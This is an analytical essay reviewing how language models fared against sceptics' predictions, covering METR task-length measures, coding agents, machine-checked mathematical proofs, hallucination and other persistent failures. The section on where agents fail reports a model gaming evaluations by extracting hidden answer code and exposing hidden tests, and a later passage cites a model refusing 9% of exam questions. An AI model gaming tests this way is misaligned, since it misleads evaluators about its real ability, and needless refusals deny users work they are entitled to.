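DeepSeek's results fit this explanation well. R1 had a lot of such training on programming contest problems, and it scored 66% on them, up from 36% for the model it started from. On SWE-bench Verified, the score rose only from 42% to 49%. DeepSeek attributed the smaller gain to having done little of this training on whole projects, because their tests take a long time to run.

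Old video games supplied a striking case in the autumn of 2026. A published game contains machine code and no readable source code. Hobbyists rebuild the source by writing a function, compiling it with the tools the original studio used, and comparing the result with the game byte by byte. 404 Media reported in October that people were using AI to do work that had taken volunteer teams years, and that decomp.dev, a site for these projects, was closing because AI had broken the community side of the hobby. TechSpot pointed out that the work suits agents because a program can check the result against the original. Code that merely looks plausible fails at once, and the agent can see which instructions differ and try again. (A perfect match still doesn't recover the names and comments the original programmers wrote, because compiling usually removes them.)

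### How long a task can be

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures agents by the length of the tasks they can finish. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced its measure, the 50% time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the agent completes in half of its attempts. It does not measure how long the agent takes, which is usually much less.

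METR has professionals do the tasks and records how long they need. It then fits a curve to the agent's successes and failures:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵝ)

Here t is the human time for a task, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction is 1/2. For GPT-5, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives METR's result as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, which implies a β of about 0.8. The same curve would put GPT-5's 99% horizon at about half a minute. METR does not publish 99% figures, because they would require many more very short tasks, but the calculation shows that an agent with a two-hour 50% horizon would be dependable only on much shorter tasks.

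The averages also hide a lot of variation between tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, never succeeded on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

GPT-2's horizon in 2019 was about two seconds. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, puts Claude Opus 4.5 at about 5 hours and Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about 12. She had predicted in January that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by early March she thought this was much too low. Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 80% success reached 3 hours 6 minutes in the spring, according to Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon*.

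By then METR was running out of long tasks, and the statistical range of its estimate for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 to 66 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added much longer tasks on 20 November (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that, with these tasks included, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

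The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than any single horizon, because the times humans need for the new tasks are mostly estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data with the uncertainty in those times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but plausible errors could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A tenfold increase in the horizon also doesn't always mean the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 minutes and of 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

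Even with this uncertainty, the prediction that language models could not carry plans through was wrong. Tasks that take several hours typically involve finding a fault, fixing it, and then finding a new one that makes sense only in light of the earlier attempts.

### Where agents still fail

Some agents pass tests by cheating, which is unsurprising because training against tests rewards whatever passes. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others, it submitted unfinished work containing code that revealed the hidden tests. Its 50% horizon is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success, but METR considers neither figure reliable.

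Agents do worse where no program can check the result. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and Faisal reports that its staff judged none of the designs good enough to use. They did rate Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts, is hard to apply to work like choosing a research direction, where success is ill-defined or slow to show.

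Ordinary office work shows a similar gap. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI, a research institute, gave six models real tasks from its own staff, and that none met the standard it sets for employees. The six included the two models with the highest scores on Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer and investor Ramez Naam used data from inside OpenAI and Google to estimate how long a real task can be if an agent is to succeed 80% of the time. He got about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long, or roughly 9 and 6 hours. Part of the gap probably arises because METR times professionals who are new to each project. They need longer than an employee who knows the code, so the same work counts as a longer task.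 That could hardly account for a factor of 30. METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with complete instructions and a clear test of success, and METR found that agents do much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests.

### Refuted, or right about prediction alone?

On one reading, these results refute the autocomplete view. Coding agents build and repair working software, even though the language models they run on still write one token at a time. Codex wrote correct new functions after training only on prediction. GPT-4 Turbo became nearly ten times as successful at repairing bugs when it could run code, without any new training, so on this reading it already had a useful ability that the earlier way of using it had hidden.

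The other reading is that the results confirm prediction alone was not enough. Kambhampati and colleagues argued in early 2024 that language models cannot plan by themselves but can help with planning if a separate program checks their proposals and returns the errors. A coding agent with a set of tests works in much the same way. When o1-preview did well on the block puzzles, the group classed it as a "large reasoning model", a different kind of system, and continued to say that language models can't plan. This reading also explains why agents are strongest where a program can check the work.

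The block puzzles are evidence against the strictest form of the autocomplete description. As far as users could see, o1-preview answered without an outside checker, so the planning ability was in the system OpenAI had trained. But the critics were right that making standard language models larger would not be enough, at least at the sizes anyone had tried, since Llama 3.1 405B still solved under 1% of the disguised puzzles.

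The two readings are compatible if the claim about prediction stays separate from the claim about language models in general. A 2022 forecast that no system built on a language model would finish a week's programming has been proved wrong, but the same forecast about a base model writing straight from a prompt has not.

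## Mathematics

A proof can read well and still be wrong, so mathematics is a good test of the claim that language models produce only plausible text. Between 2021 and 2023, sceptics made several dated forecasts about the models' mathematical ability.

### What sceptics expected

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, collected 12,500 problems from school competitions. The best language model they tested got about 7% right. They wrote that if the trend continued, simply making models bigger would be "impractical for achieving strong mathematical reasoning", and that the field would probably need new algorithms.

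In his 2022 letter *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, Marcus also predicted that in 2029 AI would be unable to convert arbitrary published proofs into a form a computer can check. Marcus and Brundage (2024) made the same task part of a bet in December 2024.

Ernest Davis, Marcus's frequent co-author, wrote the most about mathematics. His *Limits of an AI program for solving college math problems* (2022) examined a program whose developers said it solved university mathematics "at human level". He found that Sympy, a conventional algebra package, did the solving, and that the program could not handle questions that required a proof.

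*Mathematics, word problems, common sense, and artificial intelligence* (Davis, 2023) reproduced ChatGPT's attempt that January to prove Fermat's little theorem, which holds that aᵖ − a is divisible by p for every whole number a and every prime p. ChatGPT stated the theorem correctly and began with a standard method, proving it for a = 1 and then trying to get from each number to the next. Partway through, the proof asserted without justification that a − 1 is divisible by p. It concluded that aᵖ⁺¹ always leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p, which is false and was not what the proof needed to show. For example, if a = 3 and p = 5, then 3⁶ is 729, which leaves a remainder of 4.

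Davis doubted that weak common sense would matter much for constructing formal proofs, since chess programs play very well without being able to discuss an article about chess. He expected it to matter more in applying mathematics to the world. He also conjectured, "with much less confidence", that AI would have trouble reading papers written by people, but he did not conclude that it would fail at mathematical research.

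In the summer of 2023, Davis and Aaronson tested GPT-4 on 105 new science and mathematics problems in *Testing GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha and Code Interpreter plug-ins*. According to the scores listed in *Testing GPT-4-o1-preview on math and science problems* (2024), GPT-4 got 47 completely right with Wolfram Alpha and 53 with Code Interpreter.

The forecast about competition problems was the first that models exceeded. Google's Minerva got about half of the MATH problems right in 2022, after further training on mathematical text that still used next-token prediction. OpenAI's o1 reached about 95% in 2024, though it also used a new kind of training, as Hendrycks and colleagues had thought necessary. At the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold medal, and wrote their proofs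 in English.

### How Lean separates a valid proof from a plausible one

Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The idea behind it is about a century old. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, gives the mathematician David Hilbert's definition of a proof as a list of statements

A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ

in which every Aᵢ is either an axiom or follows from two earlier entries, Aⱼ and "Aⱼ implies Aᵢ". The last entry is the theorem. Lean's rules are more elaborate, but they work in the same spirit. A small program called the kernel compares each step with the rules, so confident wording makes no difference. ChatGPT's proof would have failed at the claim that a − 1 is divisible by p. Lean would have required a proof of that claim, and none exists, because 5 does not divide 3 − 1.

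Lean does not check whether a formal statement expresses the theorem people care about. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, the blog of Imperial College London mathematician Kevin Buzzard, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem. A careless statement of the theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this statement is false. Lean would reject any proof of it, but accepts it as a well-formed statement. Somebody therefore has to read the statement, which can be hard work because it may depend on thousands of lines of definitions.

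The kernel can also have bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and that some people worried an agent might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. Breitner had not seen an agent do so unless somebody asked it to. The usual precaution is to run the same proof through several independently written checkers.

A program that wrote at random and kept only what Lean accepted would produce only valid proofs, though it would make no useful progress, so a checker does not by itself refute the stochastic-parrot description. Suppose that each line a model writes has a 99.9% chance of being acceptable. A 100-line piece then passes about 90% of the time, and the model can retry the pieces that fail. The chance that 17 million lines all pass without retries is less than one in 10⁷⁰⁰⁰, so a long proof has to be built from small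 pieces. Retrying helps only if the pieces are true and together imply the theorem, and finding such pieces takes more than plausible wording.

Lean also provides a test of Marcus's prediction about published proofs. In September 2026, an Anthropic model translated a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean. Buzzard, who had been working on the same task for years, reports in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that the model followed a 1995 exposition by three mathematicians. Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026), published in November, gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to verify their own papers.

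Marcus can still partly defend his prediction because he wrote "arbitrary", and Lean still lacks the basic definitions in some fields. But by 2026 AI could already do most of what he predicted it would be unable to do in 2029. The Fermat translation also counts against Davis's more tentative conjecture about reading human-written mathematics.

### The results of 2026

The parrot claim has stronger and weaker versions. It can mean that a model copies text it has seen, recombines pieces of that text, or writes something that looks like reasoning but isn't valid. It can also mean that a model reasons validly without understanding any of its reasoning.

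In 1946 Paul Erdős posed the unit distance problem of how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A 10 × 10 grid of points with a spacing of one unit has 180 such pairs. Erdős found that a grid with a cleverly chosen spacing does somewhat better, and conjectured that no arrangement does much better. OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that one of its models had proved him wrong. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, called it the first autonomous AI result "that I find exciting in itself", as Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026) reports. Copying the prevailing view cannot explain the result, because most mathematicians had assumed that Erdős was right, according to Smithsonian Magazine.

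In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. The conjecture concerns polynomial functions whose Jacobian determinant is a constant other than zero, which means they can be undone near every point. It was that another polynomial function then undoes each of them everywhere. Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, credits the solution to an AI model and reports that mathematicians had verified it by the next morning. Cook (2026), in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, asked Claude about the conjecture and found that it had no information about the counterexample. Cook compared the model to a piece of chalk in a mathematician's hand. That may be fair as a comment on awareness, but it overlooks the model's ability to come up with formulas.

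The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, asks whether a smooth flow always stays smooth or can "blow up", meaning that a quantity such as its speed becomes infinite in a finite time. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents running on an unreleased model had found a flow that blows up, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. In their example, the fluid is pushed by an outside force, which the official problem permits.

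This result fits the recombination claim better than the Erdős disproof does. Scientific American reports that the method of using a force came from the mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, and that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University thought the proof's origins might be "murkier than they seem". But most human proofs also build on earlier methods, and nobody had published a solution. By October there was also a Lean version, which rules out the possibility that the argument only looks valid. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) includes it in a list of formalized theorems.

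On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems, by Retraction Watch's count that month. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) reports that OpenAI's model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt, so it solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts, none of which had Lean code, because of a sign error.

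About 45% of the papers came with Lean code, but Xena explains that for about 38 of 290 theorems the code does not state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code always covered the main result. The verified papers are strong evidence against the claim that models cannot reason, and they needed little human help. The withdrawn papers show that a model can still write a convincing but flawed proof, as people also do.

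**The Riemann hypothesis** was the most famous open problem in mathematics, and it concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. If each whole number x above 1 had a 1/ln x chance of being prime, we would expect about 78,627 primes below a million. There are actually 78,498. The hypothesis implies that the gap between the expected and actual counts (129 here) never grows much faster than the square root of the upper limit (1,000 here).

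On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had made with Claude. It was 17.4 million lines of Lean, with no human-readable version. A week earlier, forecasters had expected a solution in about 2035, according to *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. The statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of checked mathematics, where experts had vetted it, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several checkers accepted the proof, including two that have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*,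 reports that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors; they average about 100 lines each.

According to Alpöge's account, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, the proof adapts an argument that Sergei Stepanov used for an easier version of the problem. Stepanov's argument relies on counting some points many times over, which is hard to imitate with whole numbers. Alpöge chose the setting in which to try, and Claude proposed imitating the repeated counting with an extremely long chain of "theta lifts", a known tool from another part of number theory. Nobody had thought of combining these existing ingredients this way, and Alpöge expected the idea to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". If this counts as recombination, then recombination can produce major discoveries, and describing a model's work that way is no longer a criticism.

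Three days later, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem, as Scott Aaronson describes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). The statement concerns two quantities computed from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a 2 × 2 table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a 20 × 20 table, each has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ terms when written out in full. A shortcut gives the determinant in a few thousand operations. The proofs establish that the permanent has no comparable shortcut using only addition and multiplication, because the number of operations must grow faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

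A proof that VP ≠ VNP has to rule out every possible shortcut, so a clever example could not settle the problem as it could the Erdős problem. Both proofs have Lean versions, so the VP ≠ VNP proof is especially good evidence against the claim that models only imitate reasoning.

### Whose achievement, and what kind

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson announced the Riemann result in an ironically titled blog post, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026). He later added a note about readers who had missed the irony and scolded him for demeaning the models. He wrote the post before the proof had been fully checked, and bet that it would stand, partly because nobody had yet needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, whereas several without one had failed.

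Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but argued that people were misreading it. An exceptionally talented mathematician had guided Claude for months, and Marcus thought current AI could not have done it without the mathematician.

He is right about how this proof came about. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes repeated attempts in which Alpöge's expertise played a major role. But it also reports that almost all of OpenAI's October results, which included two proofs of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, came from a simple prompt. Human guidance therefore explains part of the Riemann proof but not the year's results as a whole.

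Marcus also stressed how much the proof depended on Lean and Mathlib, which have no counterpart in medicine or business. This is his strongest point, and it matches the record of coding agents, which do best where a program can check the work. But this dependence doesn't show that Lean did the mathematics, because Lean mostly checks steps that a person or a model proposes. More than half of the October papers had no Lean code, although checked proofs may have helped to train the model.

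Finally, he compared the result to the victory of IBM's chess computer Deep Blue over Garry Kasparov in 1997, which he called "brute force in a special-purpose way". Buckmaster had used the same comparison for Navier–Stokes, but to mark a turning point for his field. The comparison describes the technology poorly, because Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Claude models also write software and answer ordinary questions. It is more useful as a warning, since success at proofs is weak evidence that a model will be reliable at anything else.

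Marcus called the proof "hardly elegant" because it was 250,000 pages long, a figure from Alpöge's announcement. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge admitted a few days later that the figure was a joke, and that the real length is about 60,000 pages. Marcus's complaint still applies, because nobody could read 60,000 pages either.

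According to the Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), no human being can claim to understand the announced proof or take responsibility for it, and no mathematician can be fully certain that it is correct. The association wrote this on the day of the announcement. Checks that finished the next day largely resolve the doubt about correctness, but they don't help anyone understand the proof.

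De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, base the objection on what a proof should be. They argue that mathematicians have always wanted more from a proof than certainty. People should be able to share it, follow it and learn from it, and in principle anyone should be able to check it without trusting someone else. They think the flood of machine-written proofs may lead mathematicians to make this ideal explicit. By that standard, 17.4 million lines of Lean are not yet a proof, even though the theorem is true.

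It is reasonable to want mathematics that people can understand, but the parrot claim is about the model. A proof that no human can follow may still come from valid reasoning. Nesterov makes a similar point about chess programs, which beat grandmasters although no human can explain the insight behind a move by looking at the programs' numbers.

It is harder to tell whether the model understands its own proof, and checking the proof in Lean doesn't settle this. A formal proof is correct because of its form alone, so even a perfect one is no evidence that the model has learned meaning in Bender and Koller's sense. For the same reason, a lack of such meaning was never a good basis for predicting that models would fail at proofs. Davis recognized this in January 2023, even though ChatGPT could not reliably count to four at the time.

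The argument may become easier for people to understand. Alpöge expects others to simplify it massively, "likely immediately". Aaronson thinks mathematicians will be satisfied only once they can explain and reconstruct the ideas for themselves, and that this will probably take years.

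## Failures that persisted

Language models still invent court cases, even models that can prove theorems. Critics predicted that errors like this would persist, and several kinds have. A persistent failure supports the critics' theory only if it happens for the reason they gave.

### Why models make up facts

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since Kalai was born in the autumn. False statements that a model presents as fact are called hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the researchers, most of them at OpenAI, explain them in two steps, one for base models and one for post-training.

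A model can learn spelling from examples because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow none, so knowing a million of them does not help predict the next one. Suppose the training text states 100 million birthdays, and 20 million of these statements are about people whose birthday it gives only once. By a rule that goes back to Alan Turing, the share of items that occur exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of how often the next item will be new. So about 20% of further birthday questions of the same kind will be about people whose birthday the model has never seen.

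A base model has learned that a date usually follows "was born on", so it supplies one, and a random date is wrong 364 times out of 365. For this example, the theorem gives

error rate ≥ 20% − 0.5% − 1.5% ≈ 18%

The two deductions allow for the limited number of possible dates and for chance in what the text contained. The theorem also subtracts a term for how far the model's probabilities depart from the text, but training keeps that term small. The result holds even if every statement in the training text is true.

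A model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know", but its probabilities would no longer match text in which people usually state the date. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, because a program that looked up answers in a fixed list of facts, did sums, and otherwise said "I don't know" would never hallucinate.

Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but most tests reward guessing. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. Of ten widely used benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit.

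Their remedy is to tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and to deduct t / (1 − t) points for a mistake. With a threshold of 90%, a mistake costs nine points:

- If the model is 80% sure, it can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point from answering.
- If it is 95% sure, it can expect 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points.

There is good evidence that training matters this much. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) measured how often models gave a wrong answer instead of declining when a question was beyond their knowledge. GPT-4.1 did so 98 to 99% of the time, and the small GPT-5 models did so 3 to 4% of the time. All of these models write one token at a time, so this way of writing cannot explain the difference.

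Kalai and colleagues say that the autocomplete view does not explain hallucination, because their proof covers any system fitted to the distribution of text, regardless of how it produces its output. Critics who blamed the goal of imitating text were right about base models. The proof gives less support to critics who blamed the lack of a connection between words and things, because it does not depend on that claim, and a model that always admitted ignorance might lack the connection too.

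### How often it still happens

The company Artificial Analysis tests models on hard factual questions in fields such as law, health and software. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not get right, which also include those it declined or answered in part. On the company's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (October 2026), Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%.

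A model can get a low hallucination rate by often declining to answer, so the test also has a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54. That score and its hallucination rate imply that about 59% of its answers were right, 5% were wrong, and the rest were partial or missing. In November 2025 the best models scored only slightly above zero, according to Artificial Analysis (2025), and by the spring of 2026 the best score was 33. The real improvement is probably larger, because the new version of the test dropped questions that had become too easy.

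Results were less encouraging on *HalluHard* (2026), which uses 950 multi-turn conversations about law, research, medicine and programming, where an early mistake can affect later answers. Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and in more than 30% with it. The test is hard by design, so these rates don't represent everyday use, but they show that web search reduces hallucination without eliminating it.

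Models also recommend software packages that don't exist, which is dangerous because an attacker can publish malicious code under the invented name. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested five models and found that between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned were invented. The best of the five did about as well as the best model of 2024. Several of them were small, cheap models, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest ones.

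At the other extreme, Monperrus (2026), a computer scientist, asked 29 models about his biography, and several, including the GPT-5 family, made nothing up. One researcher's biography is a narrow test, but DeepSeek-V3 had failed on this kind of question.

### Invented cases in court

In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, has since kept a public database of such decisions. It held 116 in May 2025 (Willison, *AI Hallucination Cases*, 2025), 712 that December (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025), and more than 2,000 by 17 November 2026 (Hicks, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, 2026). Most of the decisions involved people representing themselves, but more than 800 involved licensed lawyers.

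Charlotin includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone relied on invented material, apart from a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The total therefore misses any invented material that nobody noticed. We also can't tell from it whether models are getting worse, because far more people now use them. In one survey that Hicks cites, 96% of students working at law firms in the summer of 2026 used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

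Case citations are the kind of fact Kalai's theory describes. Their format is regular and easy to learn, but the link between a particular name, volume and page is arbitrary, and many cases rarely come up. Specialised research tools try to solve this by retrieving real documents first, but they still hallucinated at rates of 17 to 33% in a study by Varun Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

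A program can catch an invented case by looking it up, and Hicks describes a free program that checks against 18 million citations. Such a program can't determine whether a real case supports the point a lawyer cites it for. Hicks also cites tests in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that a court had set aside, or conceded points that the client had no need to give up, and a lawyer still has to check for those errors.

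### Facts that work in only one direction

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that a model trained on "A is B" often cannot complete "B is" with "A". They invented celebrities and trained GPT-3 further on sentences such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", with 30 rewordings of each fact. Each tested fact appeared in the training data in only one order.

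| Order in training | Questions in the same order | Questions in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% right | 0.1% right |
| Name, then description | 50.0% right | 0.0% right |

A model trained on sentences that put the name before the description gave the correct name no more probability than a random one when asked who fit the description. Larger models did no better, and neither did models that were also trained on other facts in both orders.

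The researchers then tested GPT-4 on real celebrities and their parents. Given the celebrity, it could name the parent 79% of the time. For the pairs it got right, it could name the child when given the parent only 33% of the time. For instance, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. Post-training might have taught GPT-4 to withhold personal details, but base models from Meta showed the same gap.

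The reversal curse fits the autocomplete description better than any other failure in this section. A training step on "Uriah Hawthorne composed Abyssal Melodies" makes the model more likely to produce the title after the name, but nothing in that step makes it more likely to produce the name after the title. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama with GLM, a model trained to fill in missing passages using the text on both sides. On one of the reversed tasks, GLM scored about 80% and Llama 0%. Changing how Llama was trained on the new facts raised its score by about 70 points.

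*Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) explains that more text is not enough to fix the reversal curse because most facts are rare, so many will appear in only one order even in trillions of tokens. The researchers trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, which greatly improved performance on reversed questions.

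The reversal curse affects recall from training, not logic. If "A is B" is in the prompt, GPT-4 can easily infer the reverse, so a model that can search for the fact can often avoid the problem. Little published evidence shows how well the newest models do without searching. Today's chatbots can name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, but this is very weak evidence of improvement because the example became famous.

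### Small changes of wording, and letters inside tokens

Melanie Sclar and colleagues showed in 2023 that a prompt's layout, such as its spacing and the punctuation between a question and its answer, could change the accuracy of Llama 2 13B by up to 76 percentage points. In 2024, researchers at Apple added irrelevant remarks to school arithmetic problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but some models, including a reasoning model from OpenAI, subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Across the models tested, such remarks cut accuracy by up to 65%.

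The likely cause is that school math problems rarely include irrelevant numbers, so a model that uses every number is usually right. Critics described this kind of shortcut, but children learn it too. When French researchers told 97 pupils that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked for the captain's age, 76 calculated an answer.

Newer models are less sensitive, as GPT-5's results on the disguised block puzzles suggest, but they are not immune. In 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Its *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that many answers were accurate but that the chatbots were clearly inconsistent in a handful of cases. One chatbot failed to give a coherent answer at all. Random sampling may explain why the same question gets different answers on different days, though chatbots that search the web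 may also have found different pages.

Mistakes in counting letters have a different cause. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. In ten trials it answered two or three, and other chatbots gave answers as high as seven. The model receives the word as tokens, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 spelled the word out first and counted correctly.

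Miscounting the letters in a word is poor evidence that a model understands nothing, although people often cite it as proof. The model's input does not show the individual letters, and a person who had only ever heard the word spoken might also miscount them.

### Marcus's seven predictions

On Christmas Day 2022, before GPT-4 came out, Marcus, in *What to Expect When You’re Expecting … GPT-4*, guaranteed that "minds will be blown" and then made what he called seven dark predictions. In 2025 he replaced "GPT-4" with "GPT-5", cut a few lines, and published nearly the same text again as *What to Expect When You’re Expecting … GPT-5*. These are the predictions, judged against the models of late 2026:

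1. **It would still make foolish mistakes that are hard to predict.** This holds, although the mistakes are rarer. Even the top-scoring models fell short of Epoch AI's standard for its own staff, as Hong found.
2. **Reasoning about the physical, psychological and mathematical world would stay unreliable, particularly in longer problems.** For mathematics this is no longer true, and agents now complete tasks that take people days. The evidence on physical and social reasoning is more mixed. The 2022 version also said that GPT-4's medical advice would not be trustworthy, which Marcus left out in 2025.
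3. **Hallucinations would remain common and easy to induce, and safety restrictions would be either too weak or too strong.** Hallucinations are much less common in the best models, but they remain easy to find. Restrictions can certainly be too strong. Claude Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions on one difficult exam, according to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*. Its score on a test of graduate-level science was 93% when a second model took over the questions it refused, and 56% when refusals counted as failures.
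4. **Developers would not be able to connect its output reliably to other programs.** This has mostly failed, because coding agents depend on exactly such connections. In a test by Ruby on Rails (2026), the project behind a popular tool for building websites, Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 58 of 63 attempts at coding tasks. A user who needs success every time could still call 92% unreliable.
5. **By itself it would not be a general intelligence, and would remain a "turbocharged pastiche generator".** The first half holds. No language model by itself can reliably drive a car, one of Marcus's examples. The second half does not fit a model that disproves a conjecture most mathematicians believed.
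6. **Getting AI to do what people want would remain a critical, unsolved problem.** This holds. Agents that cheat on programming tests are one example.
7. **Large language models would turn out to be only part of the solution, alongside systems with more structure and built-in knowledge.** This is undecided. Developers did move beyond making models bigger, and they now use tools and proof checkers. But they mostly trained language models to reason and use those tools, and built in little knowledge by hand.

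In January 2025 Marcus wrote that the seven predictions had "largely held true" for every model released in 2024, with the last one pending. That was fair for most of them at the time. Two years later, the third and sixth are still good forecasts, the fourth is mostly wrong, and the second is wrong about mathematics.

Marcus could reuse the text partly because the problems were real and partly because the wording is loose. He doesn't quantify words like "reliable" and "common", so a model that errs once in ten answers and one that errs once in a thousand could both confirm the first prediction. His list also doesn't include a mechanism that a test could isolate. He attributes the failures to the lack of internal models of the world, but hallucination and excessive caution both depend heavily on what developers reward.

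### Forecasts that the problems would soon be gone

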